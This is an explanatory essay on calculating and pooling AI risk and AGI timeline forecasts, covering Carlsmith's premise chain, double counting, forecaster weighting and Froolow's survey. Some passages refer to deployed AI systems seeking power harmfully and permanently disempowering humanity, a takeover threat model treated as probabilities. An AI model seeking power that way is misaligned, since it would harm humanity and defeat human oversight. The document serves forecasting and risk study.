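| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
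| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.1% is a risk by a date. A reader who multiplies it by her own probability of AGI by 2070 repeats the first premise. To use her own timeline, she has to remove Carlsmith's 65%, which leaves

80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.9%.

If she thinks it 95% likely that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, her total is 95% × 7.9%, or 7.5%.

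In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, his original probabilities for the other five premises would have given only 7.9%, so he must have raised at least one of those as well.

He might have had to do so even if his only new evidence had been about timelines. The 7.9% is the chance that everything else also happens by 2070. That leaves five years for developers to deploy APS systems and for the systems to overpower humanity if they become feasible in 2065, but forty years if they become feasible in 2030. A reader who moves arrival much earlier but doesn't change the other five probabilities is still allowing for late arrivals, so her total will probably be too low.

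The first premise is about whether building APS systems is feasible, while most timeline forecasts estimate when someone will actually build AGI, which already depends on whether anyone has a strong incentive to build it. Suppose the reader's 90% is the probability that APS systems will exist by 2070. If she replaces the 65% with it and keeps the 80% for incentives, she gets 7.1%, but the 80% mostly repeats a doubt already included in her 90%. If she drops the 80%, on the view that developers who have built such systems will also want to deploy them, she gets 90% × 9.9%, or 8.9%. And if her forecast is for AGI, with abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, its date may be too late for systems that need only the abilities that confer power.

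*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) moves Carlsmith's deadline into a separate claim, that the relevant systems will exist in the "not-too-distant future". This makes it easier to discuss the rest of the argument without agreeing on dates. But someone must choose a year before the claim can have a probability to multiply by.

### A personal estimate that starts with 2040

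People often use chains of this kind to work out their own views. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) considers 11 claims, each of which would avert disaster if true. One is that AGI is not coming soon, which he defined in 2025 as not arriving by 2040. He now gives this claim a 5% probability, down from 15%. His chain gives a 42.2% chance of doom, up from 37.5% in 2025.

Almost all of the increase from 37.5% in 2025 to 42.2% in 2026 comes from the timeline step. Without that step, the estimates are 44.1% (37.5/0.85) for 2025 and 44.4% (42.2/0.95) for 2026, so his view of how dangerous AGI would be has hardly changed. He became less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, which raised his estimate, and more confident that people could stop a rogue system, which lowered it by nearly as much.

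Even that increase depends on his choice of 2040 as the cutoff. The chain treats AGI that arrives after 2040 as harmless, and Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, called the year "totally arbitrary". Suppose AGI is certain to arrive eventually and is as dangerous after 2040 as before it. Including later arrivals then adds 15% × 44.1%, or 6.6 points, to the 2025 figure, and 5% × 44.4%, or 2.2 points, to the 2026 figure. His total risk would be 44.1% in 2025 and 44.4% in 2026, so the update mainly moves risk from after 2040 to before it.

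The chain requires AGI to arrive by 2040 but puts no deadline on the catastrophe, so the 42.2% is also not the risk of catastrophe by 2040. Robins wrote in a 2025 post that a long gap between AGI and superintelligence would affect only how soon doom came, but described the post's final figure as the chance of doom by 2040.

That final figure shows how a correction can count doubt about timing a second time. The original 2025 post reached 30.6% from the chain, then multiplied it by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 to get 2.76%. Robins applied the 0.2 because sceptical forecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had put the risk by 2100 at only 0.12%. That estimate reflected how late they expected AI to displace humans, but Robins had already taken off 15% for the chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040. To the extent that the forecasters were sceptical about timing, the 0.2 counted that reason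 for optimism again.

Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. But a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. A 30.6% chance corresponds to odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.09, gives odds of 0.04 to 1, which is a probability of 3.8%. A commenter on the post noticed that Robins's method could never produce more than 9%, because even certain doom would come out at 100% × 0.09. In 2026 Robins described the whole approach as "completely wrong" and dropped it.

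### Double counting inside a model

In a simulation, the extra multiplication may be a single line of code. Suppose a program runs the illustrative forecast 10,000 times. In each run it draws an arrival period, looks up the conditional risk and records it. About 1,000 runs draw "later or never" and record zero. The average over all the runs is 12.25%, apart from random variation. If the programmer then multiplies this average by 90% because AGI may not arrive by 2100, the result falls to 11.0%, which is too low because the zeros already account for that possibility.

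She could instead write the program to draw only from dates before 2100. The average would then be 13.6%, and multiplying by 90% would be correct. The last line of code alone doesn't show whether the multiplication belongs there, but she can test it by setting the conditional risk to 100% in every period before 2100. The total should then equal the probability of AGI by 2100, which is 90%. The faulty program gives 90% × 90%, or 81%.

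A forecaster can also count early arrivals twice. Suppose she starts with the 13.6% risk given AGI by 2100. She decides this is too low because AGI will probably come before 2035, when it would be more dangerous. So she raises it to 17.3%, the average risk for arrivals before 2035, and multiplies by the 90% chance of AGI by 2100 to get a total of 15.5%. But 61% of the weight in the 13.6% already comes from arrivals before 2035. By raising the figure, she treats the other 39% as if it also came from arrivals before 2035.

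A premium makes sense if the original average was based on later arrival dates. Suppose an older source used the same risk curve but gave the four periods before 2100 arrival probabilities of 10, 15, 30 and 35%. Its total risk would be 2 + 2.25 + 3 + 1.75, or 9 percentage points, and its risk given AGI by 2100 would be 9/90, or 10%. A reader who prefers the dates in the illustrative forecast should replace the source's arrival probabilities with that forecast's, which raises the 10% to 13.6%, and add no further premium.

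Doubt about dates can also leak into the later steps of a chain. Suppose progress in AI is equally likely to be fast or slow. AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. AI has a 60% chance of outrunning the safeguards if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. A catastrophe happens if AGI arrives by 2040 and AI outruns the safeguards. Averaged over both speeds, AGI by 2040 has a 60% chance, and AI outrunning the safeguards has a 40% chance. Treating the steps as independent gives 60% × 40%, or 24%. The correct calculation takes each speed separately:

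50% × 90% × 60% + 50% × 30% × 20% = 27% + 3% = 30%.

The 24% is too low because the slow futures reduce it twice. They lower the chance of AGI by 2040, and they also lower the average chance that AI outruns the safeguards, even though most of them were already excluded because AGI arrives after 2040 or not at all. AI outruns the safeguards in 50% of the futures in which AGI arrives by 2040, since three quarters of those futures have fast progress.

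The error can also go the other way. If fast progress made the safeguards better, so that the 60% and the 20% changed places, the correct answer would be 18%, but the independent calculation would still give 24%.

TD_Pilditch argues that multiplying probabilities along a chain assumes that each step has a single cause, and gives an example in which this makes the estimate too high. In the example, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, so the chance that it is built is 24%. He then adds a 60% chance that developers have a strong incentive to build it. If AGI is feasible, they build it 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it. The chance that AGI is built falls to 16.8%.

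But the fall comes from the 80%, which is inconsistent with the new numbers. Averaged over both cases, the chance that developers build a feasible AGI is 60% × 90% + 40% × 5%, or 56%, and 30% × 56% is also 16.8%. A chain gives the right answer even when its steps share causes, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Estimating conditional probabilities is hard in practice. Carlsmith conditions every premise on the ones before it, but he lists the difficulty of imagining such conditions as a possible source of bias in a long chain of premises. Someone who doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 has to set that doubt aside when she estimates the alignment premise and imagine a world in which they are feasible. If she relies on her overall expectations about the future instead, her doubt about timelines will also affect her alignment estimate.

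### How to check an estimate

Five checks catch most of these errors:

1. Find the exact question or formula behind the figure. Write down the outcome, the milestone and every date it contains.
2. Ask what the figure would be if AGI were certain not to arrive by the horizon. A figure that would fall to about zero already includes the chance of arrival. If the question would no longer make sense, because it begins "given AGI", the figure is conditional.
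3. Multiply a conditional figure once, by the probability of exactly what follows the word "given". The milestone and the dates have to match.
4. Before putting a new timeline into an old estimate, divide out the old one. Then reconsider what is left, since the new dates may change how much safety work gets done and how much time remains for a catastrophe.
5. In a model, set every conditional risk to 100%. If the total differs from the probability of arrival by the horizon, look for an extra multiplication or a missing period.

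## Combining forecasters who disagree about dates

A forecaster who knows exactly what a risk estimate includes still has to decide whose dates to use. In November 2026, one group expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, while a large panel of experts had recently given 2050 as its median date for AGI. The average of the two years wouldn't be a forecast of anything, because the groups were dating different events under different assumptions.

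### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, three members of the project had each given a full probability distribution for the date of the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

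The other forecasts come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus collects dates from anyone who wants to forecast, and about 1,800 to 1,900 people had answered each of its two main AGI questions by July 2026. The AI Impacts date comes from the newest round of its survey of AI researchers.

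| Forecasters and date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027, according to every author |
| The same | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
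| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| The same | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |

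Each milestone is harder than the other in some respects. The "first general AI system" on Metaculus must be able to assemble a model car, which takes robotic skill that the institute's definition doesn't require. But it only has to pass a fixed set of tests, whereas the institute's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Even wordings that sound equivalent can produce dates decades apart. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116.

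The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. If the remaining 40 points were spread evenly over the second half of the century, at 0.8 points a year, the cumulative probability would reach 50% in about 2063. Treating 2050 as the experts' unconditional median would then put the date about 13 years too early.

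The AI Futures Project's condition has the opposite effect, because it removes futures in which people choose to go slower. After the pauses of 2026, a forecaster might give a substantial slowdown a 30% chance. If she also gives AI better than top experts a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 despite a slowdown, and takes 50% from the middle of the project's range, her unconditional probability is

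0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

She has to make adjustments like these before she pools anything.

### A milestone that comes after the danger

Some milestones are so demanding that a catastrophe could happen before they are reached. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) answered a contest question about AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean AI already doing most human work for under $25 an hour. They estimated its likelihood by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

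| Step by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Nothing derails progress: regulation (70%), delay caused by AI (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or depression (95%) | 38% | 0.4% |

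The 0.4% may be a reasonable answer to the contest's question, but most of the later steps are about cost and scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that neither matters for an attack that has to work only once, such as designing a virus to wipe out humanity. Their step about delay considers a future in which the milestone has not arrived, but a superintelligent, expensive AGI already exists and warns people to slow down.

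A forecaster who fears such an attack might count only the first two steps, which gives 24%. With a conditional risk of 20%, she would add 24% × 20%, or 4.8 points, to her total risk, compared with 0.08 points if she used the 0.4% for cheap, widely deployed AGI. The 24% is probably too high, since the first systems might cost too much for anyone to run, and a war or a ban could still stop them. If all five causes of derailment apply in full, it falls to 9% and the contribution to 1.8 points, which is still more than 20 times the 0.08 points.

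### Three ways to pool

Once forecasts cover the same milestone under the same condition, they can be combined in several ways. Two hypothetical forecasters, Nadia and Piet, use the same definition of AGI and assume nothing about its arrival. The table shows their cumulative probabilities and the results of two ways of pooling them with equal weights.

| AGI by the end of | Nadia | Piet | Mixture | Geometric mean of odds |
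|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| 2035 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% | 35% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| 2060 | 94% | 50% | 72% | 79.8% |
| 2100 | 98% | 70% | 84% | 91.4% |

The crudest method, averaging the medians, gives too late a date here. Nadia's median is 2030 and Piet's is 2060, so the average is 2045. The mixture's median is 2035, and it has reached 62.5% by 2045. The average is too late because Nadia is more confident than Piet. She puts 30 percentage points into the five years after her median, while his probability is spread over decades. Averaging medians also fails if someone gives AGI less than a 50% chance of ever arriving, since that person has no median.

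A mixture averages the probabilities themselves. For 2030 it gives (50% + 5%)/2, or 27.5%.

The geometric mean of odds combines forecasts as ratios of "yes" to "no". A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. The product of these odds is 0.053, its square root is 0.229, and converting back to a probability gives 0.229/1.229, or 18.7%. This method moves the combined forecast towards whoever is more certain, so its probability is lower than the mixture's in 2030, when Piet is nearly sure that AGI won't have arrived, and higher in 2100, when Nadia is nearly sure that it will have.

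On large sets of resolved questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score better than the plain average. It suits yes-or-no questions on which forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Its defect for arrival dates is that the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the years. Subtracting the pooled probabilities in the table gives a 31.3% chance of arrival in 2031–2035 (50% − 18.7%), which is higher than either Nadia's 30% or Piet's 15% for those years. Pooling the 30% and 15% directly gives 21.6%. The mixture gives 22.5% either way.

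This makes the mixture the better default for calculating risk, which requires a probability for every period. It is also simple to interpret: if one of the forecasters is roughly right, each forecaster's weight is the probability that they are the one. Its main weakness is that it can be too cautious when the forecasters have reached similar views on separate evidence.

An average of medians can hide large disagreements about later dates, as the August forecasts of Lifland and colleagues show. Their three medians for the Automated Coder average out at December 2028, and Kokotajlo's is about two years earlier than Lifland's. But Kokotajlo is 90% confident of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland is barely above 50% for that date and doesn't reach 90% until October 2070. Halstead's probability for April 2030 is somewhere between his 50% in January 2029 and his 90% in January 2050. If it is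 60%, an equally weighted mixture of the three forecasts gives (90% + 51% + 60%)/3, or 67%, by April 2030.

### A broad mixture or the best forecaster?

Equal weights are only a starting point, and Ord would weight the forecasts differently from the short-timelines forecasters. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that a narrow forecast is hard to defend while well-informed people disagree. Anyone who holds one must think it very unlikely that the others see more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their arguments.

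Ord adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Every leading estimate that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The three forecasts he would be content to mix came from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. All three forecasters had answered the same question in 2023, about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, so their forecasts can be mixed without first adjusting for different milestones.

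The argument is weaker if some forecasters have earned more trust. Astral Codex Ten makes this case for Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what he expected from the next five years of AI and got most of it right. Among the misses it lists, American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI that could beat humans at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he had predicted. He also expected a wave of AI-generated propaganda that didn't appear.

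Kokotajlo's later predictions, in the AI 2027 scenario, were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, progress that the scenario predicted would take a year takes 16 months. That error is fairly small compared with the errors of forecasters who expected little progress, and both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress. A reader could reasonably give more weight to people who had expected fast progress.

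One way to weight forecasters by their track records is to compare the probabilities they gave with what happened. If Nadia gave an event 60% and Piet gave it 20%, its occurrence favours her by 3 to 1. Starting from equal weights, hers rises to 75%, and the combined probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 50% to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. If four such successes came from questions that tested different things, they would justify odds of 81 to 1, leaving Piet with almost no weight. The odds should stay much closer to 3 to 1 if all four questions asked whether AI would improve on similar benchmarks.

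A good record on short-term questions may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. Sanders gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043. He had won a top prize in a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 sign-ups, and he worked at OpenAI. His co-author Allyn-Feuer had warned in print on 24 January 2020 that the new coronavirus might become a pandemic and kill tens of millions of people. Kokotajlo also has a good record, but the two sides can't both be right about the coming decades unless their different milestones explain the gap.

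Explicit models at least let readers see which assumption produces a date, and can show how much the date depends on it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it predicted that AI would speed up AI research less before then. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

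That history supports moderate weights. A reader can give the AI Futures Project more weight than a random expert, because its members publish their assumptions and correct them, but not so much that its dates drown out other forecasts. One revision of its model moved the dates by more than the roughly two years separating its members' medians.

### Forecasters who share their evidence

Treating forecasters as independent overstates the evidence when they rely on the same data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for the coding tasks that a model can complete half the time. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project called the trend in this measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws. If ten forecasters extrapolate this trend and the tasks turn out to be unrepresentative of real work, all ten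 will be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose an onlooker and two forecasters all start at 50% for AGI by 2035, and each forecaster then finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, which moves them to 80%. If the forecasters found separate evidence, the onlooker should multiply her odds by 16, which takes her to 94%. If they found the same evidence, she should multiply her odds by only 4, which takes her to 80%.

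For larger groups there is a convenient formula. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then their average is about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters of the same quality. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are worth 10/6.4, or 1.6 independent ones. A hundred are worth only 1.7.

Forecasters who rely on the same evidence should also each get less weight in a mixture. Suppose three forecasters extrapolate the trend in METR's task lengths and each gives 70% to AGI by 2035, while a fourth uses economic data and gives 20%, and a fifth uses a survey and gives 10%. Weighting all five equally gives 48%. Counting the first three as one forecaster gives (70% + 20% + 10%)/3, or 33%. The right answer is probably in between, because people who use the same trend still make separate judgements about whether it will continue.

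Even those judgements may not be independent. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making them twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. The gain would have to double 4.25 times to get there. He estimated from Anthropic's staff surveys that it was doubling every 3.6 months, which would put the Automated Coder about 15 months away. Partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, he instead used a doubling time of five months and got 21 months, or May 2028. Anyone who averages Kokotajlo's result with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

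The project combined this method with two others, one based on task lengths and one on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Its members found this somewhat encouraging. But each method sets only one input, the amount of effective computing power that an Automated Coder needs. All three use the same model for everything else, so their dates could agree even if that model is wrong.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement.

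Lifland and colleagues named this report as the biggest reason for their new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that many other people had shortened their timelines because of it. Few of them could check it, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's own team. The report is still important evidence, because METR saw data that nobody outside Anthropic had seen before. But ten forecasts that moved because of it add little more than one new observation and ten opinions about how far to trust it.

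### Pooling dates and risks together

Nadia and Piet also disagree about how dangerous AGI would be. Nadia gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does. Piet gives 20% and 5%. There are two ways to pool their estimates of the risk from AGI that arrives by 2035:

| | AGI by 2035 | Risk if it arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Piet | 20% | 5% | 1% |
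| Average of their totals | | | 16.5% |
| Average of each column, then multiply | 50% | 22.5% | 11.25% |

If the onlooker thinks that either Nadia or Piet has the right overall view, and that each is equally likely to, the answer is 16.5%. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because it gives Piet's low risk half the weight even if AGI arrives by 2035. Nadia considered that four times as likely as Piet did, so if it happens, her view should get 80% of the weight. The pooled conditional risk is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%, and multiplying that by the average 50% chance of AGI by 2035 gives 16.5% again.

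The error can also make the risk look too high. If Nadia gave a 5% conditional risk and Piet gave 40%, their totals would be 4% and 8%, which average 6%. Multiplying the averages would still give 11.25%.

The 11.25% figure is correct in one situation, when the onlooker thinks that being right about dates has nothing to do with being right about danger. She then has four equally likely combinations to consider, including Nadia's dates with Piet's risk and Piet's dates with Nadia's. Their totals are 32%, 4%, 8% and 1%, which average 11.25%. But dates and dangers are often connected. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has a reason both to expect AGI soon and to think that safety work won't keep up. An onlooker who gives even odds to the views being connected or unconnected should report about 13.9%.

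When there are several periods, one calculates each forecaster's total risk from her own dates and risk curve, then averages the totals.

### Froolow's "dissolving" argument

The same choice explains much of a well-known low estimate. Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, given that someone invents AGI, at about 1.6%. He had asked 42 readers of rationalist and effective altruist websites for the probabilities of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's chain without its premise about timelines. Multiplying the average answers gave a much higher figure:

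97.2% × 72.8% × 62.5% × 85.1% × 57.0% × 87.2% = 18.7%.

When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Froolow argued that the 18.7% figure doesn't account for how uncertain people are about each step. He ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six. A single low draw can keep the product low even when the others are high. For example, four draws of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%. About half of the simulations therefore ended with a risk below 3%, while roughly one in twenty reached 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all the simulations was 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

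Readers objected to the choice of average. If there is an even chance that the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%, because out of 200 such worlds, 3 of the first hundred and 33 of the second would end in catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds would give 11%, which leaves out 14 of those 36 catastrophes. The simulation's overall risk also can't be 1.6%, because it gives a 7.6% chance of a risk above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%. The plain average of all the simulations is about 9.6%.

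Each of Froolow's simulations represents a possible world with its own level of risk, so the overall chance of catastrophe is the plain average across them. Froolow had reasons for preferring the geometric mean, which can be a good way to combine people's opinions on a single question, but someone who bet on the basis of 1.6% would lose money if the simulation were accurate.

Another objection is that he built those worlds by drawing each step from a different respondent, which assumes that optimism about one step is unrelated to optimism about the next. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two respondents at random for each step, the average step is 54.5% and the average total is 54.5% to the sixth power, or 2.6%.

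When a reader raised this point, Froolow went back to the survey and multiplied each respondent's own six answers:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn from different respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own six steps | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The bottom right figure is the average of the results from each respondent's view taken as a whole, as is the 16.5% for Nadia and Piet. It is close to the 18.7% he started from. Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean, and the rest from shuffling the answers.

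The structure of the questions also affects the estimate. A respondent who has no idea about any of the six steps might answer 50% each time, which would imply a risk of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If the survey had instead listed six independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, the same answers would imply a risk of 98.4%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that in models where humanity has several layers of protection, someone who is indifferent about each layer should expect a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers depend on one another. One remedy is to estimate the risk with several structures and average the results, weighting each structure by its plausibility.

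Froolow was right that an average leaves out information. Someone who is certain that the risk is 18% and someone who gives even odds to 3% and 33% should accept the same bets today but react differently to evidence. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 10% chance of happening in the low-risk world and a 50% chance in the high-risk one. After an accident, the odds favour the high-risk world by 5 to 1, and the second person's estimate rises to 5/6 × 33% + 1/6 × 3%, or 28%. Without one, it falls to 13.7%. The overall chance of an accident is 30%, so the average of the two updated estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 13.7%, which is still 18%.

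The person who is certain of 18% would learn nothing from the accident. For the other person, it is worth investigating which world she is in, and this was the main practical advice in Froolow's essay. He thought the most useful thing to investigate was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. His respondents as a whole gave such an AI a 57% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, while the self-described experts among them gave it 76%.

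## Revising the weights as time passes and forecasts move

The illustrative forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027–2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, the forecaster must remove that 25% from her table and decide what to do with the remaining probabilities.

### When a period ends without AGI

She deletes the period and renormalises the remaining probabilities, which total 75%, by dividing each by 0.75 so that they add up to 100% again. If she has learned nothing else, she leaves the conditional risks unchanged.

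| AGI arrives in | Probability in 2027 | Probability in 2030 | Conditional risk | Contribution in 2027 | Contribution in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 25% | 0% | 20% | 5.00 points | 0 |
| 2030–2034 | 30% | 40% | 15% | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| 2035–2049 | 20% | 26.7% | 10% | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 2050–2099 | 15% | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Later or never | 10% | 13.3% | outside the horizon | 0 | 0 |
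| Sum | 100% | 100% | | 12.25% | 9.67% |

Her total risk by 2100 falls from 12.25% to about 9.7%, but the risk from arrivals in 2030–2034 rises from 4.5% to 6%. The earlier count of 10,000 futures shows why both changes are right. AGI arrived in 2027–2029 in 2,500 of them, and 500 of those ended in catastrophe. She can now rule out all 2,500. The other 7,500 contain 725 catastrophes, or about 9.7%. AGI that arrives in 2030–2034 still causes 450 catastrophes, which is 6% of 7,500 futures but only 4.5% of 10,000.

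In general, if a period with arrival probability p and conditional risk R ends without AGI, a total risk of T becomes

(T − pR) / (1 − p).

The total falls if R is higher than T and rises if R is lower. If AGI arriving in 2027–2029 had carried a risk of only 5%, the original total would have been 8.5%, and reaching 2030 without AGI would have raised it to 9.7%.

Renormalising can also move a median by more than the time that has passed. In his essay for Forethought, Ord discusses a distribution of Kokotajlo's that gives AI at least as good as top human experts a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, with a median of 2030. If January 2029 comes without it, 72% of the original probability remains, and the new median is the date by which the old cumulative probability reached 64% (28% plus half of 72%). The old cumulative probability was 63% in January 2033, so the median moves to early 2033.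 Newspapers might report that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction by three years, although his view of AI need not have changed.

Before deleting a period, the forecaster has to be sure that AGI didn't arrive in it. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below but can't say exactly when they have entered it. He mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current AI already counts as AGI, though he sets a higher bar. The forecaster should apply the definition she used in her original forecast, because if she raised the bar afterwards, she would count an arrival as a delay.

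### How non-arrival shifts trust between forecasters

If AGI doesn't arrive by a forecast date, that also counts towards each forecaster's track record. Nadia gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and Piet gave it 5%. If 2030 ends without AGI, Piet will have given that outcome a 95% chance and Nadia 50%. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should then lower Nadia's weight from 50% to 50/(50 + 95), about 34%.

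The onlooker doesn't have to do this as a separate step if she renormalises the mixture.

| | Nadia | Piet | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2031–2035, as forecast at the start | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |
| AGI in 2031–2035, given none by the end of 2030 | 60% | 15.8% | 31.0% |

Dividing 22.5% by 72.5% gives 31.0%. Averaging the forecasters' updated probabilities using their updated weights gives the same answer, since 34.5% × 60% + 65.5% × 15.8% = 31.0%. An easy mistake is to renormalise each forecast but keep the old equal weights, which gives 37.9%. This is too high because Nadia's weight should have fallen after an outcome that Piet had considered almost twice as likely as she had.

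The mistake is larger for risk, because Nadia also thinks AGI is more dangerous than Piet does. She puts the conditional risk at 40% and he puts it at 5%, so after 2030 their estimates of the risk from AGI arriving in 2031–2035 are 24% and 0.8%. The combined risk is 8.8% with the new weights and would be 12.4% with the old ones.

A single missed date should rarely discredit a forecaster. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. An onlooker might trust him and Piet equally and suppose that Piet gave 5%. If 2028 passes without the event, that onlooker should lower Kokotajlo's weight from 50% to 43% (0.73/(0.73 + 0.95)). Ord expects the public to be harsher when 2027 ends, because so many people heard *AI 2027* described as a firm prediction.

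Forecasters can also gain or lose trust before any AGI date passes, if their models make predictions about the intervening years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI that could complete eight-hour tasks on METR's suite with 50% reliability by August. That didn't happen. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster but not dramatically so.

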